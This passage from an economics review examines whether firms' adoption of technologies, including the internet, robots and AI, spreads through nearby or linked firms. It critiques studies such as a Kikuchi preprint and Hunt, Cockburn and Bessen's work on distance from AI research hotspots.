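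After 15 months, only five of the 35 firms with the die had adopted it, along with one of the 79 that received nothing and none of those given cash. Six of the 79 had ordered the die and four had received it, so more of these firms evidently knew of the die than used it. The one that adopted it was one of the city's largest firms and had ordered 32 dies. It probably learned of the die through the experiment, although the owner of another large firm had already seen the cutting pattern in China. Because so few firms adopted the die, Atkin and colleagues left the analysis of spillovers to a separate project.

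While the study was still running, Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues (2014) wrote in a policy brief, *Spillovers in Technology Adoption*, that preliminary observations appeared to show clear evidence of spillovers, and listed this among the messages they intended to deliver. The 2017 article doesn't support that claim, but it doesn't show that spillovers are absent either, since firms could hardly learn from neighbours that weren't using the die.

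The way firms paid their workers held back adoption. More than 90% of the firms paid cutters by the piece, and the new die slowed the cutters down, so some cutters told their employers that it saved little. In a second experiment, the researchers randomly selected a group of firms and offered one cutter and one printer in each a bonus of about a month's pay for showing the owner that they could use the die. Of the 13 firms in this group that hadn't yet adopted the die, five did so within six months, compared with none of 13 in the comparison group. A nearby adopter may therefore have little effect on a firm whose workers stand to lose from the technology.

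Spillovers can also fail because adopters have no reason to share what they know. In Ghana, Morgan Hardy and Jamie McCasland taught a weaving technique to randomly chosen owners of garment firms. According to the research programme PEDL, some owners adopted the technique, but it hardly spread to untrained firms. The researchers then created demand for garments made with the technique at randomly chosen firms. Trained owners who received this demand taught about 400% more of their peers than other trained owners did. The study's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, which records economic experiments, attributes this to a greater willingness to teach and reports no evidence that practice had made these owners better able to teach.

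A newer experiment in Bangladesh had a clearer result. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Social Learning and Technology Adoption* describes a study of how efficient sewing-machine motors spread among 505 leather-goods firms in Dhaka in 2022 and 2023. The motors used 71% less electricity with no loss of capacity, but many managers had never heard of them. The researchers gave managers different amounts of information about the motors and concluded that firms learn from other firms, according to *Social Learning among Urban Manufacturing Firms* (2025), a summary from CDEP, a research centre at Columbia University. Learning may have been easier here than in Sialkot because the main obstacle was that managers didn't know about the technology, and neighbouring firms could tell them about it.

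### How influence fades with distance

Economists who study local influence often describe its decline with distance by the formula

effect = a·exp(−kd)

where d is the distance to an adopter, a is the effect at no distance and k is the rate of decay. The effect halves every ln 2/k kilometres. If k is 0.0435 per kilometre, for example, the half-distance is 0.693/0.0435, or 16 km. An adopter next door that raises a firm's chance of adopting by ten points would raise it by five points from 16 km away and by 2.5 points from 32 km.

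The effect never reaches zero, so any limit to its reach depends on a choice of cut-off. The distance at which a fraction f of the original effect remains is −ln(f)/k. With the same k, this gives:

| Share of the effect that remains | 50% | 10% | 5% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 16 km | 53 km | 69 km | 106 km |

In the preprint *Dual-Channel Technology Diffusion*, Kikuchi (2025) reports this value of k for the spread of six technologies, including AI and cloud computing, among 500 firms between 2010 and 2023. Kikuchi describes 69 km as the boundary beyond which spillovers are negligible, and recommends that governments plan technology clusters with a radius of about 70 km. However, the 69 km figure comes from a 5% cut-off and does not mark a sudden change in spillovers. With a 1% cut-off, Kikuchi calculates a distance of 106 km.

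The data are a more serious problem. Kikuchi doesn't name a source for the 500 firms' adoption, locations or supply links, so other researchers can't check them. The preprint's descriptions of the data also conflict. It gives the greatest distance between any two firms as 892 km, but their longitudes range from −122.4 to −71.0 degrees, roughly from San Francisco to Boston. At the latitudes it reports, firms at those extremes must be at least 3,900 km apart. The text gives the adoption of generative AI in 2023 as 69%, but the accompanying table gives 53%.

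Even with sound data, Kikuchi's method would not isolate influence. It relates a firm's adoption to its distance from the nearest firm that had adopted by the previous year. This distance shrinks as adoption grows, even if firms do not influence each other. If firms and adopters are scattered at random, the average distance to the nearest adopter is 1/(2√D), where D is the number of adopters per square kilometre, so a fourfold increase in adopters halves it.

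In the preprint, AI adoption rises from 12% in 2010 to 76% in 2023. If 500 firms were spread over 25,000 square kilometres, a density Kikuchi uses in a policy example, this rise alone would reduce the average distance to the nearest adopter from 10.2 km to 4.1 km. An exponential curve through these two pairs of adoption rates and distances has a half-distance of 2.3 km, even though the calculation includes no influence between firms.

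Kikuchi's equation has a separate constant for each year, which should remove this effect of growth over time but doesn't remove the effect of sorting. If the university town and the resort cover equal areas, a firm in the resort is on average 1.6 times as far from its nearest adopter, because the resort has fewer software firms. Kikuchi's one-year lag doesn't solve this, for the same reason that a lag fails in the example of the two towns.

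Kikuchi's estimated limit of 69 km is not usable evidence of how far influence extends. Kikuchi argues that omitted factors cannot matter much because the curve explains over 99% of the variation. But industry alone explains the two towns' adoption rates perfectly, so a close fit does not rule out a large role for omitted factors. The estimated limit is also between 68 and 71 km for all six technologies, when influence should reach different distances for different technologies. A firm can subscribe to generative AI from anywhere, while connected sensors may need local installers.

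In the preprint, Kikuchi also claims that conventional methods overstate effects by 61%, based on an event study of the COVID-19 pandemic. The event study treats every firm as affected from 2020, which leaves no unaffected firms for comparison. Its equation includes yearly constants that already absorb anything that happens to all firms at once, so the equation can't measure a separate effect of the pandemic.

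Kikuchi's evidence for influence through supply chains has a similar flaw. The preprint multiplies the value of each supply link by 1 if both firms have adopted a technology, by 0.5 if one has and by 0.1 if neither has. It then calculates the network's algebraic connectivity, a number that is higher when a network is harder to split into separate parts. Since adoption raises the weights, it also raises this number, whether or not any firm influenced another. If a share p of firms adopt at random, the average weight is

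p² + 0.5 × 2p(1 − p) + 0.1(1 − p)² = p + 0.1(1 − p)²

As AI adoption rises from 12% to 76%, the average weight rises from 0.20 to 0.77, or by about 290%. The network measure would therefore correlate strongly with adoption even if adoption did not reinforce itself through supply chains. Kikuchi reports that the measure rose by 380% for AI and that its correlation with adoption averaged 0.955 across the six technologies, and treats this as evidence of such reinforcement.

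Some of the reported values don't fit the preprint's own formula. Nobody had adopted generative AI in 2010, so every link should have had a weight of 0.1. Kikuchi gives the network measure as 7.93 with all weights set to 1, so it should be a tenth of that, or 0.79. The preprint instead reports 4.68, the same figure as for big-data analytics, which 18% of firms had already adopted. For AI in 2023, the reported measure is higher with the adoption weights (22.48) than with all weights set to 1 (21.77), although reducing the weights of links can't raise it.

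## Did location matter for earlier digital technologies?

Sounder evidence on location comes from older technologies, starting with the commercial internet. When it reached American businesses in the mid-1990s, some observers expected remote firms to gain the most, because it would make up for their distance from customers and suppliers. Others expected firms in big cities to lead in using it, because they could more easily find technicians, fast connections and experienced users to learn from.

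### Email everywhere, online business in cities

Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein (2003), in *How did Location Affect Adoption of the Commercial Internet?*, tested these predictions with a market research firm's survey of 86,879 US business establishments (single workplaces, such as a factory or an office). The establishments, which responded between June 1998 and December 2000, all had more than 100 employees and made up about half of US establishments of that size.

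The survey covered many uses of the internet, which Forman and colleagues sorted into two groups. Basic use meant things like email and web browsing. Advanced use meant a substantial investment in online business, such as running purchasing, customer service or production planning over the internet. They estimated that by the end of 2000, 88.6% of establishments had at least basic use and 12.6% had advanced use. The rates varied with the size of the metropolitan area:

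| | Rural areas | Under 250,000 people | 250,000 to 1 million | Over 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic use | 85.1% | 75.5% | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Advanced use | 10.6% | 9.9% | 11.2% | 14.7% |

Large cities led on both measures, but they also had more establishments in industries that handle a lot of information, such as finance and professional services. Forman and colleagues therefore compared establishments of similar size in the same industry. In this comparison, those in large cities were 0.6 percentage points less likely than rural ones to have basic use, a difference small enough to be due to chance. They were still 1.1 points more likely to have advanced use. Differences in industry and other recorded traits therefore explain nearly three quarters of the original 4.1-point gap in advanced use.

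Cities had a greater advantage in the industries that used the internet most. In those industries, an establishment in a large city was 20% more likely to make advanced use of the internet than a similar one in a rural area.

The San Francisco Fed's *City or Country*, a summary of this research, describes the adjusted comparison as a test of whether moving the same establishment from Chicago to Peoria would change its chance of adopting. The test is valid only if firms did not choose their locations with the internet in mind, which is plausible because the internet's rapid spread took most firms by surprise. When Forman and colleagues included only the 23,436 establishments in the survey firm's database before 1995, the results barely changed. But cities might also have had more ambitious managers, a difference the survey did not record, and it would not take many of them to produce a one-point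 gap.

### Why complex uses favour cities

A rural warehouse could get email in 2000 with little more than a telephone line, since dial-up providers served almost the whole country. To take orders online, it had to connect a website to its stock records, change how its staff handled orders and find someone to fix the system when it broke. Economists call this work co-invention, because the user has to invent part of the technology. It costs less in places with many programmers and consultants.

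The rank model shows how slightly higher costs in the countryside can produce the pattern Forman and colleagues found. Suppose firms' gains from email are spread evenly between zero and €10,000 a year, and email costs €1,000 in the city and €1,100 in the countryside. Then 90% of city firms and 89% of rural firms adopt it. Suppose also that gains from online ordering are spread evenly between zero and €150,000, and that it costs €120,000 in the city and €130,000 in the countryside. Then 20% of city firms adopt it, but only 13% of rural firms. In this example, neither technology costs over 10% more in the countryside, and no firm's decision is influenced by other firms.

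Forman and colleagues' main analysis also assumes that each establishment decides independently. It shows that cities offered an advantage for advanced uses, but not how much of that advantage, if any, came from technicians, fast connections or conversations with other users.

Forman and colleagues came closer to measuring influence when they studied firms with several establishments. An establishment was more likely to adopt if more of its sister establishments had done so. To test whether this relationship was causal, they used the average population and density of the sisters' locations as an instrument. The relationship was no longer statistically significant, and they concluded that unrecorded traits of the parent firms had produced it. However, city size changes adoption by only about one percentage point in their results, so the instrument is probably weak, and sister establishments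 may have influenced each other more than this test could detect.

### How long jobs take to spread

The advantage of cities could be temporary. *The diffusion of new technologies* (Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues, 2025) studied how jobs involving 1,286 technologies, identified from the text of patents, spread across the United States. Previous studies had mostly followed one technology at a time, because researchers had to decide for themselves what counted as a technology and find data on it.

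Kalyani and colleagues took about three million patents by US inventors and listed the 17 million two-word phrases that occurred at least twice in the same patent. They then removed every phrase that appeared in a large collection of American English from before 1970. Of the 1.5 million that remained, they kept the 36,563 that occurred in the most heavily cited patents. Some of these described problems or management ideas, such as "greenhouse gases" and "performance metrics", so they looked up each phrase on Wikipedia and kept it if the page had a section with a heading like "applications" and none with a heading like "symptoms". Research assistants who classified a sample of pages by hand agreed with this filter 73% of the time. Finally, the researchers dropped technologies without a clear surge in patenting after 1976.

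Each technology's date of emergence was the start of that surge, which was 1994 for machine learning. A technology's pioneer locations were the urban areas that together accounted for at least half of its patents over the next ten years. For machine learning, these were New York, Seattle, San Jose and San Francisco. Of the technologies that company executives and investors discussed most, 56% came from Silicon Valley or the big cities between Boston and Washington.

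Kalyani and colleagues then searched about 200 million online job adverts from the 2010s and found 51 million that mentioned one of the technologies. In a sample they checked by hand, 91% of the mentions referred to something the employee would do. The adverts measure hiring rather than adoption, so a university spin-off that advertises for ten engineers appears ten times.

They measured concentration with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of local shares of a technology's jobs divided by their average. It would be zero if all 917 urban areas had equal shares. The coefficient fell by 18.5% in the first decade after a technology emerged, and they estimated that jobs would take more than 50 years to disperse fully.

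The adverts end in 2019, at most 43 years after any technology in the data emerged, so the estimate depends on the trend continuing. Concentration reaches zero after 54 years if it falls by the same amount every decade, but a third of it remains by then if it falls by 18.5% of what is left each decade.

Low-skill jobs spread much faster than high-skill ones. Kalyani and colleagues inferred each job's skill level from the education of people in the same occupation. By this measure, 57.1% of a technology's jobs required a degree in the year it emerged, falling to 50.2% after 30 years. Pioneer locations kept a disproportionate share of the high-skill jobs for about four decades, because research, development and production stayed there while jobs that only used the technology moved out. For example, one advert in the data sought someone to enter data on a touch screen, which a person can do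 anywhere, whereas an engineer who designs touch screens may still need to live near San Jose.

The researchers found signs that as technologies became standardised, they spread to less skilled workers, and little sign that training or experience drove this spread. This fits the internet's history, since users have less to co-invent when a product is standardised.

Job adverts may overstate how fast technologies spread. Employers stop naming a technology once everyone takes it for granted, and those in pioneer locations may stop first. These locations' share of the adverts would then fall even if their share of the jobs did not.

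The results show a lasting advantage of location, especially for skilled work, but they don't show whether employers influenced each other. A hospital in Ohio might begin to advertise for machine-learning skills because a nearby hospital had, or because the software had become cheaper and easier to use, and its job adverts would look the same in either case.

### Distance between countries

Economists have found that distance also matters between countries. *The Spatial Diffusion of Technology* (Comin, Dmitriev and Rossi-Hansberg, 2013) covers 20 technologies, including computers, mobile phones, the internet and cash machines, in 161 countries over about 140 years. Adoption here means use per person in each country, such as the number of internet users per person, so the data don't distinguish firms from households.

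For each country and year, Comin and colleagues multiplied the logarithm of every other country's adoption by its distance from that country, then added up the results. As a technology spreads, this sum grows fastest for countries far from the leaders. They found that countries with a faster-growing sum adopted more slowly, even after adjusting for income and permanent differences between countries. A sum one standard deviation lower was associated with adoption 0.17 standard deviations higher.

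They explained this with a version of the epidemic model in which people adopt a technology when they meet someone who uses it. The frequency of meetings falls exponentially with distance, as in the formula for fading influence. For the typical technology, it fell by 73% with every 1,000 km, or by half about every 530 km. But the model assumes that technology spreads only through meetings, so it can't be used to test whether influence exists. The 73% is how quickly influence would have to fade with distance if meetings explained the whole pattern.

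The data also limit the distances over which such a study can detect effects. Comin and colleagues note that local studies found effects that became negligible within a couple of kilometres. National averages would not show such effects.

The model predicts that distance matters less as a technology spreads, because people need to learn of it only once. A permanent disadvantage of remoteness would not produce this pattern. Comin and colleagues found the pattern in 13 of the 20 technologies across all countries, and in 19 among the 15 earliest adopters of each. The four digital technologies fit the prediction less well. All of them show the pattern among early adopters, but only mobile phones show it in the full sample.

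Shared circumstances could still explain the results. If several neighbouring governments license mobile networks in the same year, their citizens will buy phones at the same time without learning from each other. Comin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out such causes, but argue that they would have to differ between technologies, because a country that adopted one technology quickly was only slightly more likely to adopt another quickly (the average correlation was about 0.2). Australia, for example, was slow to adopt tractors and air freight but fast to build railways.

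Comin and colleagues also find that north-south distance slowed adoption more than east-west distance, which is harder to reconcile with chance meetings. They put the difference at a factor of 47, although their reported estimates imply about six. Even the smaller gap is too large to be explained by the difficulty of travel, and phones work equally well at any latitude. They suggest that old trade routes ran along lines of latitude. If so, distance partly reflects historical ties between countries, and the study is only suggestive evidence of influence.

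### Broadband and cloud computing

Local network infrastructure can also speed up adoption. By 2000 almost any American firm could dial in to the internet, but broadband was mostly available in cities. Comparing firms with and without broadband access to measure its effect on adoption would be misleading, because telecoms companies build first where they expect customers.

Researchers get around this by studying networks that arrived in different places at different times for reasons unrelated to local firms' plans. In Norway, a public programme extended broadband during the 2000s, but limited funding meant it reached some municipalities years later than others. Anders Akerman, Ingvil Gaarder and Magne Mogstad used this timing as an instrument in a 2015 study of how broadband affected firms' productivity and wages. More firms used broadband once their municipality had access, and access caused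 the increase if the order of the rollout was unrelated to firms' plans.

Access to one technology can also lead firms to adopt the next. Timothy DeStefano, Richard Kneller and Jonathan Timmis studied British firms' use of cloud computing (renting computing power and software over the internet). They used the arrival of fibre broadband in a firm's area as an instrument for the firm's cloud use. This evidence is useful for AI because most firms reach AI tools through the same connections.

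These studies provide better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of cities, but they estimate the effect of infrastructure. They can't rule out influence between firms, because a new network reaches a whole area at once. Suppose that broadband raises the share of local firms using the cloud by ten points. All ten could be a direct response. But if each one-point rise in local adoption led to a further 0.3-point rise (a reaction slope of 0.3), a direct response of seven points would also grow to ten, since 7/(1 − 0.3) = 10. If fibre reached only some streets in a town, a researcher could separate the direct response from influence between firms by checking whether cloud use also rose among firms on the other streets.

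### Robots and the firms that install them

Industrial robots depend on local services more than most digital technologies do. A new robot arm is not programmed for any particular task. Firms called integrators choose the right model, program it, fit it into the production line and maintain it. Leone (2024), in *Global Robots*, cites an estimate that such services make up two thirds of the price that users pay. If an arm costs €40,000, the customer pays about €120,000 in total. Cutting the price of the services by a quarter would save as much as halving the price of the arm.

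Manufacturers can ship robot arms around the world, but someone has to install them on site. Leone found that ten multinationals accounted for about 90% of global robot sales and had over 600 sales branches between them, yet they sold fewer robots in countries further from their headquarters.

Robot use is also very uneven within countries. *The Characteristics and Geographic Distribution of Robot Hubs in U.S. Manufacturing Establishments* (Brynjolfsson, Buffington and colleagues, 2023) analysed a Census Bureau survey that asked roughly 35,000 factories how many robots they were using in 2018. The tenth of urban areas with the most robots had over 77% of the total, while half of the areas had almost none.

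Some areas have more robots because they have more factories, or more of the kinds of factories that use robots. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore compared each area's adoption rate with the national rates for its industries, and called the areas furthest above those rates "robot hubs". Adoption still differed widely between states within the same industry. Among vehicle makers, fewer than 1% of factories had robots in the quarter of states with the lowest adoption, compared with 39% in the top quarter.

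An area with at least one robot integrator was 20 to 25 percentage points more likely to be a robot hub than an otherwise similar area without one. Hubs also had more union members and more production workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that these relationships may not be causal, since integrators have a strong incentive to open where factories already want robots.

They also found that a factory was more likely to use robots if many others in the same industry and area did. The data cover a single year, so the reflection problem makes it hard to tell whether this is a peer effect. They describe adjusting for the size and age of factories and firms, but part of the relationship may come from the industry itself. Car factories, for example, use more robots wherever they are, and a car factory's neighbours in the same industry are also car factories.

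Békés, Bonfiglioli and colleagues (2025), in *Integrators and Robot Adoption*, used Hungarian tax records of sales between firms from 2015 to 2021 to identify 352 integrators and their customers. They counted a firm as an adopter if it spent more than €15,000 in a year on imported robots or on purchases from integrators. Of the 3,762 adopters, 95% bought from integrators and did not import robots on any significant scale themselves. Some of these purchases may have been for other equipment, which would make the 95% too high. The firms that did import robots were generally larger.

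Hungarian integrators cluster more than their customers do. Békés and colleagues measured this with an index that would be 0.05 if firms were spread evenly across the country's 20 regions and 1 if they were all in one region. It was 0.19 for integrators, 0.13 for robot adopters and 0.11 for manufacturers in general. Many integrators therefore seem to serve customers in other regions. Hungary is small enough that an engineer can drive to most factories and back in a day, so a "local" service may cover a much larger area than an American city.

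If early adopters attract an integrator to their region, they make robots cheaper for the next factory there, even if the firms never speak to each other. This would be a peer effect that works through a shared supplier. To establish it, researchers would need to show that earlier adopters drew integrators to the region and that those integrators then led other factories to adopt. The American and Hungarian studies show only that integrators and robots tend to be in the same places.

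Békés and colleagues have some evidence on how foreign supply affects integrators. Most integrators buy mainly from one foreign country, so they tracked how much those countries exported to other middle-income economies, which should not depend on demand in Hungary. When a country's exports to those economies rose by 10%, the sales of integrators that relied on that country rose by about 1%, although the estimate is imprecise. They conclude that better foreign supply encourages Hungarian firms to adopt robots. Better supply would also be a correlated shock, because if German equipment improved, several customers of the same integrator might automate in the same year without having noticed each other's robots.

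## Do firms near AI research or linked to AI users adopt sooner?

Unlike robots, software doesn't need someone to install it on site. But few AI products worked off the shelf in the 2010s, so a firm that wanted AI usually needed people who could build or adapt it. Much of the research these people used came from a limited number of universities, laboratories and companies. If that knowledge didn't spread easily over distance, firms far from these places should have been slower to adopt AI.

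### Distance from AI research

Hunt, Cockburn and Bessen (2024), in *Is Distance from Innovation a Barrier to the Adoption of Artificial Intelligence?*, tested this idea in the United States. They compared the country's 722 commuting zones outside Alaska and Hawaii. Commuting zones are clusters of counties that roughly share a labour market. They counted the AI papers and patents from each zone up to 2006, counting each publication once per author, and classed the 31 zones with a count of at least 1,000 as AI hotspots. Los Angeles, Boston and the area around Washington, D.C., each had a count above 6,000, and New York, Pittsburgh and San Jose each had a count above 4,000.

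They then measured how fast employers in each zone increased their demand for AI skills, using 200 million online job adverts from 2007 to 2019. Nationally, the share of adverts listing such skills rose from 0.07% to 0.75%. Later hiring can't have created the hotspots, because the publication counts stop before the adverts begin.

In the median zone, the number of AI adverts per 10,000 rose by 9.4 over seven years. Being 200 km farther from the nearest hotspot reduced this growth by about 1.6 adverts, or 17%. (The article's conclusion gives 19%, but the estimates imply 17%.) Distance had less effect on whether a zone's AI share grew at all. The share grew in 76% of cases, and an extra 200 km lowered the chance of growth by 3.4 percentage points.

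Hotspots tend to be large cities, which have many other advantages. Hunt and colleagues therefore adjusted for the distance to the nearest large city and for each zone's population, its own AI research and the share of its job adverts involving information technology. These and other adjustments roughly halved the effect of distance. Unrecorded differences could explain some of the rest.

Even if distance from research slowed the growth of AI jobs, the reason may be that companies planning to use AI chose to start up near hotspots, rather than that existing firms farther away adopted later. Hunt and colleagues think such location choices are likely to be important, since about half of the US firms that mention AI on their websites are less than five years old.

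The result also concerns nearness to research, not to other adopters. In terms of the reflection problem, it resembles a response to neighbours' engineers rather than to neighbours' adoption. If firms are responding only to the engineers, paying a few remote firms to adopt AI would not lead others to follow.

### Why papers seem to matter more than patents

Hunt and colleagues also defined separate hotspots for papers (at least 1,000) and patents (at least 20). When they looked at patents alone, an extra 200 km from a patent hotspot was associated with 10% lower growth in AI jobs. But zones far from one kind of hotspot are usually far from the other too, so this result might reflect distance from paper hotspots instead.

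Papers and patents can be studied separately because they were not always concentrated in the same places. Pittsburgh produced many papers but few patents, while New York, San Jose and Seattle produced many patents. When Hunt and colleagues included distance from paper hotspots and distance from patent hotspots in the same regression, an extra 200 km from a paper hotspot was associated with 17% lower growth. The figure for patent hotspots fell to about 5.5%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. They warn that studies of patents alone may mistake the influence of scientific papers for that of patents.

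The results don't establish why papers would matter more than patents. Places that publish many papers may also train many graduates, whom nearby firms can hire, while a patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention. The difference may also arise because patents made up only 2.7% of the publications, which makes their effect hard to measure.

This part of the result is less certain than the effect of distance. When Hunt and colleagues left out 2007 to 2014, the effect of patent hotspots nearly doubled and became statistically significant, while the effect of paper hotspots hardly changed. An earlier abstract from the project, Bessen, Cockburn and Hunt's *Is Distance from Innovation a Barrier to the Adoption of Artificial Intelligence?*, even reported that distance was a greater barrier when patents made up more of a hotspot's publications.

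### State borders and other explanations

Hunt and colleagues found that travel time didn't explain the effect of distance, which suggests that distance doesn't hinder AI mainly by making meetings harder. Among zones equally far from a hotspot, AI jobs grew no more slowly in those with longer journeys to it. Time zones had no detectable effect either. AI jobs grew faster in zones whose employers were also hiring computer specialists in the nearest hotspot, but this didn't explain the effect of distance.

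The travel-time test is not decisive. Travel time rises with distance, so the effects of the two are hard to separate, and travel time on its own did predict slower growth. The flight times also date from 2024, after the period of the adverts.

State borders explained more of the effect of distance. Growth in AI jobs was higher by 36% of the median in zones whose nearest hotspot was in the same state, and adjusting for this alone removed 46% of the effect of distance. However, these zones all have a hotspot in their state, which could help in other ways, such as through a state university. After separating these influences, Hunt and colleagues attributed 20% of the effect of distance to the border between a zone and its nearest hotspot. That figure matches their regression of average growth. The same steps give about 25% for median growth, which is the basis for the 17%.

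A state border may discourage people from moving, even though it doesn't limit access to research papers. Hunt and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Riley Wilson, which found that Americans are three times as likely to move to a county in their own state as to an equally distant one in another state. Firms across the border may therefore struggle to hire AI specialists from the hotspot. Direct evidence for this is lacking, as past migration from the hotspot did not explain the effect of distance. However, the migration data covered movers of all occupations in the 1990s, so a small flow of engineers could easily go undetected.

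### Do job adverts measure use or development?

Because job adverts reveal firms that build AI more readily than firms that only subscribe to it, Hunt and colleagues looked separately at occupations and skills that suggest different activities:

| Adverts | Likely activity | Effect of an extra 200 km on growth in the AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in computing and mathematics | Developing AI | 11% lower |
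| Developers of software applications | Adapting AI to new purposes | 28% lower |
| Network administrators | Using AI | No reduction |
| Image processing, often for health jobs | Using AI | Small and statistically insignificant |

Distance therefore seems to have slowed the development and adaptation of AI more than its use. Hunt and colleagues call the evidence on adoption mixed, with weak signs that in education and health, distance made AI adverts less likely to appear at all. In an earlier abstract, Bessen and colleagues reported no convincing effect of distance on adoption, "perhaps because there is as yet little adoption."

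Another difficulty is that the effect came mostly from adverts that didn't name an employer, according to slides for a 2022 talk on the project (Bessen, Cockburn and Hunt, 2022). These made up about a third of the total, and employment agencies place most such adverts. A 10% greater distance from a hotspot reduced the growth of AI jobs by 6.5% of the median in these adverts, but by only 1.1% in adverts from named employers, which could be due to chance.

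Bessen and colleagues suggested that firms turn to agencies when they can't find suitable workers locally, so agency adverts would show the effect of distance most clearly. But if some of these adverts gave the agency's location instead of the workplace's, the pattern would partly reflect where agencies have offices. Either way, the 17% is not a typical remote firm's delay in adoption.

In *AI Adoption in America* (2024), Kristina McElheran and colleagues analysed about 850,000 firms' responses to the Census Bureau's 2018 Annual Business Survey, which asked firms directly about their use of AI. Fewer than 6% of firms used at least one of machine learning, machine vision, natural language processing, voice recognition and automated guided vehicles. Weighted by employment, the rate was just over 18%.

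Early use of AI was also geographically uneven, and a handful of "superstar" cities and emerging hubs led adoption by start-ups. This agrees with Hunt and colleagues' view that new firms were important in the geography of early AI. But a survey from a single period can't show whether start-ups learned from their neighbours or founders moved to those cities because they already planned to use AI.

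### Evidence from company websites

To study links between firms as well as their locations, researchers need to know which firms use AI and which deal with each other. Dahlke, Beck and colleagues (2023), in *Epidemic effects in the diffusion of emerging digital technologies*, took this information from the websites of 1.14 million firms in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, collected in early 2022.

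They searched the sites for words related to AI, which appeared in 247,846 paragraphs. Many of these were news items or blog posts, so they classified 3,000 paragraphs by hand and used them to train a language model to separate superficial mentions from "deep" knowledge, such as AI in a firm's products, services or internal processes. A firm counted as an adopter if the model found at least one deep paragraph on its site. In a check of 204 firms, the model was correct about 92% of the time.

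By this measure, 1.5% of firms had adopted AI, compared with about 10% in surveys from several European countries. Dahlke and colleagues explain that firms are less likely to advertise minor uses and that their model is best at finding firms that develop AI. The measure can also count fairly weak evidence as deep knowledge. Their examples include a coffee machine whose maker says AI makes it easy to operate, and an apprenticeship that promises work on "future topics such as robotics or artificial intelligence".

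Dahlke and colleagues used hyperlinks between websites to map relationships among 380,805 firms, then looked for three "epidemic" effects in this network. A firm might imitate adopters in its region or industry, even without direct contact (they call this mimetic pressure). It might learn from firms it has links with. Or it might benefit from being well connected in the network of firms that know about AI, where information can also arrive indirectly.

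All three measures were associated with adoption. Dahlke and colleagues report the change in a firm's chance of adopting AI for a one-unit increase in each measure, but a full unit is often far outside the range of the data. For example, the regional estimate of 0.19 means that a ten-point rise in other local firms' adoption would go with a 1.9-point rise in a firm's own chance, but no region had an adoption rate above 6%. The last column of this table instead shows the change for an increase of one standard deviation, a typical difference between firms. These results are approximate because the published standard deviations are rounded.

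| Measure | Reported effect per unit | Typical difference | Difference in the chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption rate in the firm's region | 0.19 | 1 point | 0.2 points |
| Adoption rate in the firm's industry | 0.20 | 3 points | 0.6 points |
| Share of links that lead to firms with deep AI knowledge | 0.09 | 3 points | 0.3 points |
| The same, counting only links in both directions | 0.20 | 0.4 points | 0.1 points |
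| Number of links in the AI network, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.5 points |

These differences are sizeable, given that only 1.5% of firms have adopted AI. The two reported effects are almost equal, but industry matters more than region on this scale because adoption varies much more between industries than between regions.

Links to firms with deep AI knowledge predicted adoption more strongly than links to firms that only mentioned AI. The association was also stronger when two linked firms had similar websites, which might mean that firms learn more easily from partners in a similar business. Physical distance between linked firms made no detectable difference. This is consistent with Hunt and colleagues' findings, since distance may prevent firms from forming a relationship but matter little once they have one.

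### What a single snapshot of links can't show

All of these effects are correlations, as Dahlke and colleagues emphasise. They adjusted for firms' size, age, location in a town or city, broad sector and region, and for a score of innovativeness based on the firms' websites. But two neighbouring medical-device makers may still both use AI because it suits their products. In the earlier example of two towns, differences between industries alone produced a slope of 0.99, so sorting could easily produce a slope of 0.19.

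Hyperlinks raise a further problem, because adoption can create them. Suppose a logistics company buys route-planning software from an AI developer. The developer links to the company in its list of customers, and the company links back when it announces the partnership on its own site. The logistics company then counts as an adopter with a close tie to a source of AI knowledge, even though the tie formed only because it had already adopted.

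The third effect is the least reliable, because a firm's own adoption appears to affect the measure of its position. Dahlke and colleagues describe the AI network as firms with AI knowledge, the firms connected to them and the links between these two groups. Suppose a firm has ten links, one of which leads to a firm that knows about AI. If the first firm doesn't use AI, its other nine links may fall outside the network. Once it adopts AI, all ten count. Its measured position therefore improves even if its relationships stay the same, so adopters will tend to look better connected than other firms even if connections have no influence on adoption.

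Dahlke and colleagues repeated the analysis with a survey of almost 1,400 Swiss firms, which reported their own use of AI in 2019 and 2020. All three effects remained statistically significant. This makes it less likely that the results only reflect what firms choose to put on their websites, but it doesn't rule out sorting. Dahlke and colleagues also used the two years of survey data for a test they call very simplistic, and they describe the result as only a slight indication that links and changes in adoption are associated.

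Researchers could collect the same websites every few months to see whether links to AI users usually appear before or after adoption. But a link that appears first may not have caused the adoption, since a firm that has already decided to adopt AI may look for partners who know about it.

### Generative AI by state and city

The websites and job adverts date from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Since then, firms anywhere with an internet connection have been able to use AI without hiring an engineer. *How small businesses are really using AI around the country* (Scribner, 2026) describes a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,474 small-business owners, in which 66% used AI for productivity and 64% to write marketing content, but only 15% to write or debug software. All the owners had graduated from a Goldman Sachs training programme, so they may not be typical.

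If specialised knowledge was the main barrier to AI, generative AI should have weakened the link between research and use. State figures for the first half of 2026 are consistent with this. Resume Now, a careers company, calculated them from the Census Bureau's business survey. The Taiwanese news report *美國企業AI導入速度不同調 各州使用率差異顯著* (方, 2026) gives these rates:

| Place | Businesses using AI |
|---|---|
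| Washington, D.C. | 27.7% |
| Arizona | 24.4% |
| Colorado | 24.0% |
| Washington state | 23.1% |
| California | 20.8% |
| Texas | 20.8% |
| United States | 18.9% |
| New Mexico | 14.7% |
| Mississippi | 13.7% |
| West Virginia | 13.5% |

Washington, D.C., was in one of the three largest hotspots in Hunt and colleagues' data and still leads in AI adoption. But California, home to Los Angeles and San Jose, is only 1.9 percentage points above the national rate. New York City, another large hotspot, is below the national average and has not closed the gap this year, according to BKReader's *New York AI Adoption Remains Below National Average* (2026). Denver, Phoenix and Washington have the highest rates among large metropolitan areas, according to Wink's *The cities using AI the most aren't the ones building it* (2026).

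The University of South Florida's *2026 E-Insights Report* (2026) finds that the older technology centres of San Jose, Austin and Boston lead in the share of businesses that expect to use AI in the next six months.

Small differences between states mean little. Poleg warns in the notes to a map of the same survey (*Business AI use by state*) that sampling variation and suppressed figures limit precise comparisons. The rates also count firms rather than jobs, so a city where a few large companies develop a great deal of AI could still have a low rate.

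### How much does the mix of industries explain?

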